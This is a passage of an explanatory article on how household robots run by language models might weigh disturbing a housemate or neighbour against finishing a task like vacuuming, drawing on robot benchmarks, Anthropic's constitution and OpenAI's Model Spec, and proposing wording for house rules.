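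Both answers are sensible, but Kim and colleagues designed every episode to have one appropriate outcome. Here, they decided that getting through the door justified interrupting someone's call for a few seconds. The test therefore measures whether a model's choice matches theirs, but not how long it would delay its task to avoid interrupting the caller.

A different kind of test could measure that by keeping the scene the same and varying only how long the robot has to wait, as the caring coefficient varied in Craft World. If a robot will postpone a job by 10 minutes, but not by 12, to spare a housemate 5 minutes of noise, it is acting as if its bystander weight is between 2 and 2.4. An owner could then compare two robots on this number, even though neither has a setting for it.

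### What simulated homes leave out

Both studies make perception easier for their simulated robots than it would be for real ones. NormAct numbers the objects, and LUDIUS labels the faces it recognizes and names whoever is speaking. A real robot would have to work out for itself whether a murmur from the next room is a work call or the radio.

Time also stops in LUDIUS while the model is generating a response. In a real hallway, a robot that takes five seconds to choose a considerate action could block a doorway for that long. Neither study measures how much time people lose, so a robot could pass every episode and still be slow and tiresome to live with.

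Failed attempts prolong the disruption. Huang and colleagues tested ten models on 182 tasks that involved handling objects with a robot arm or gripper. The most successful, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 47.8%. A robot that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so it would be in people's way for about twice as long as planned.

The software around the model also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46.2% of the episodes in three of the household weeks with a minimal connection to the robot, and 79.5% with better tools, memory and instructions. Two robots that use the same model could therefore differ greatly in how considerate they are. Kim and colleagues say that real robots could use the same commands, but caution that a good score does not show a robot would be reliable in a real home.

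### Vacuuming while a housemate is on a call

Suppose a resident tells the robot to vacuum the living room and goes out until evening, while a housemate is on a call there with half an hour left. Waiting for the call to end would inconvenience nobody, so the robot should wait if it notices the call and gives any weight at all to disturbing the housemate.

Now say that guests are arriving in 20 minutes. Vacuuming takes 5 minutes, and if the robot doesn't do it, the resident will have to spend 8 minutes sweeping. (The numbers are invented.)

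| Option | Resident's loss | Housemate's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum at once | 0 min | 5 min of the call |
| Ask the housemate to change rooms, then vacuum | 0 min | 1 min |
| Wait for the call to end | 8 min | 0 min |

If the housemate is willing to move, asking them to is better than vacuuming immediately at any positive weight on the disruption, and better than waiting at any weight below 8. If the housemate can't move, the robot should vacuum at a weight below 1.6 and otherwise wait. The exact weight matters much only when the housemate can't move, so written guidance would be most useful there.

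*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's general guidance on how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should follow, from people whose interests it should consider. The resident who asked for the vacuuming is a principal, but the housemate is one only if the robot takes instructions from everyone in the home. Anthropic wants Claude to use good judgment about the interests and wellbeing of people who are not principals. So if a housemate who is not a principal shouts "not now", the robot doesn't have to treat this as an order, but the shout is excellent evidence of how much the noise matters.

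The housemate also has some indirect protection, because Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's unstated standards, and few residents want a robot to ruin a housemate's call. This works well for people who live together, but it would protect a pedestrian less, because a delivery customer will never meet the pedestrian and may have no preference about how the robot treats strangers.

Asking the resident by phone each time isn't a good solution either. Anthropic lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying, but its guidance doesn't cover when a decision is important enough to ask about.

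### Judgment, side effects and social norms

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its counterpart to the constitution, in October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the values behind the new version, two of which clearly apply to the housemate. Minimizing harm includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms.

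The noise is foreseeable, and most people know not to vacuum next to someone on the phone, so these values favor waiting or asking. However, OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and the resident wants the floor clean before the guests arrive. The values give the robot reasons on each side, but they don't settle how long it should delay cleaning to spare the person on the phone a minute of noise.

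Examples could help a household robot weigh disruption to bystanders against its task. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the revision's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A useful example for a household robot would involve a housemate who can't move while guests are on their way, rather than a resident who is out until evening.

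In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects a model that acts on its own to fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects." In a version of the Spec that it has since replaced, OpenAI (2025) recommended controlling side effects to limit the damage from mistakes in carrying out a task. That reason covers a robot that knocks over a lamp, but it fits the vacuum's noise less well, because the noise is a normal part of cleaning and not a mistake.

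There is a good argument for leaving such decisions to the robot's judgment. Anthropic notes that rules often fail to anticipate every situation, and that following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. A ban on vacuuming during calls, for example, would be a nuisance in a home where someone is on calls all day. But Anthropic acknowledges that relying on judgment makes behavior less predictable and harder to evaluate. If the housemate can't predict when the robot will start, they can't plan a call around it.

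### Writing the rule at home

Unlike people on a sidewalk, residents can fill part of this gap by agreeing beforehand on when the robot may disturb them. The reversed-rules test suggests that current models will often follow such rules if they are written down, even unusual ones.

The wording matters, though, because a robot told "Don't vacuum when someone is on a call" might never vacuum, just as the rule against interrupting conversations left many robots without directions. One of the house rules in LUDIUS avoids this problem by forbidding use of the speakers from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. but letting the television run silently with captions, so the robot knows how to do its job within the rule. A similar rule for vacuuming could be: "If someone is on a call, clean another room first. If the floor can't wait, ask them once whether they can move."

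Under the second sentence, most of the tradeoff is decided in advance. The robot may interrupt briefly when the floor is urgent, but the person on the call makes the final decision, since they know better than the robot how important the call is. The robot still has to notice the call and know when the guests are coming. The resident could include the arrival time in the original instruction.

A house rule only reflects the interests of the people who wrote it. A downstairs neighbor who had no part in writing it also hears the vacuum and can't see when it is about to start. If the robot cleans another room during a call, it might move the noise to above the neighbor's bed, so the residents would also need to ask the neighbor which hours should be quiet.
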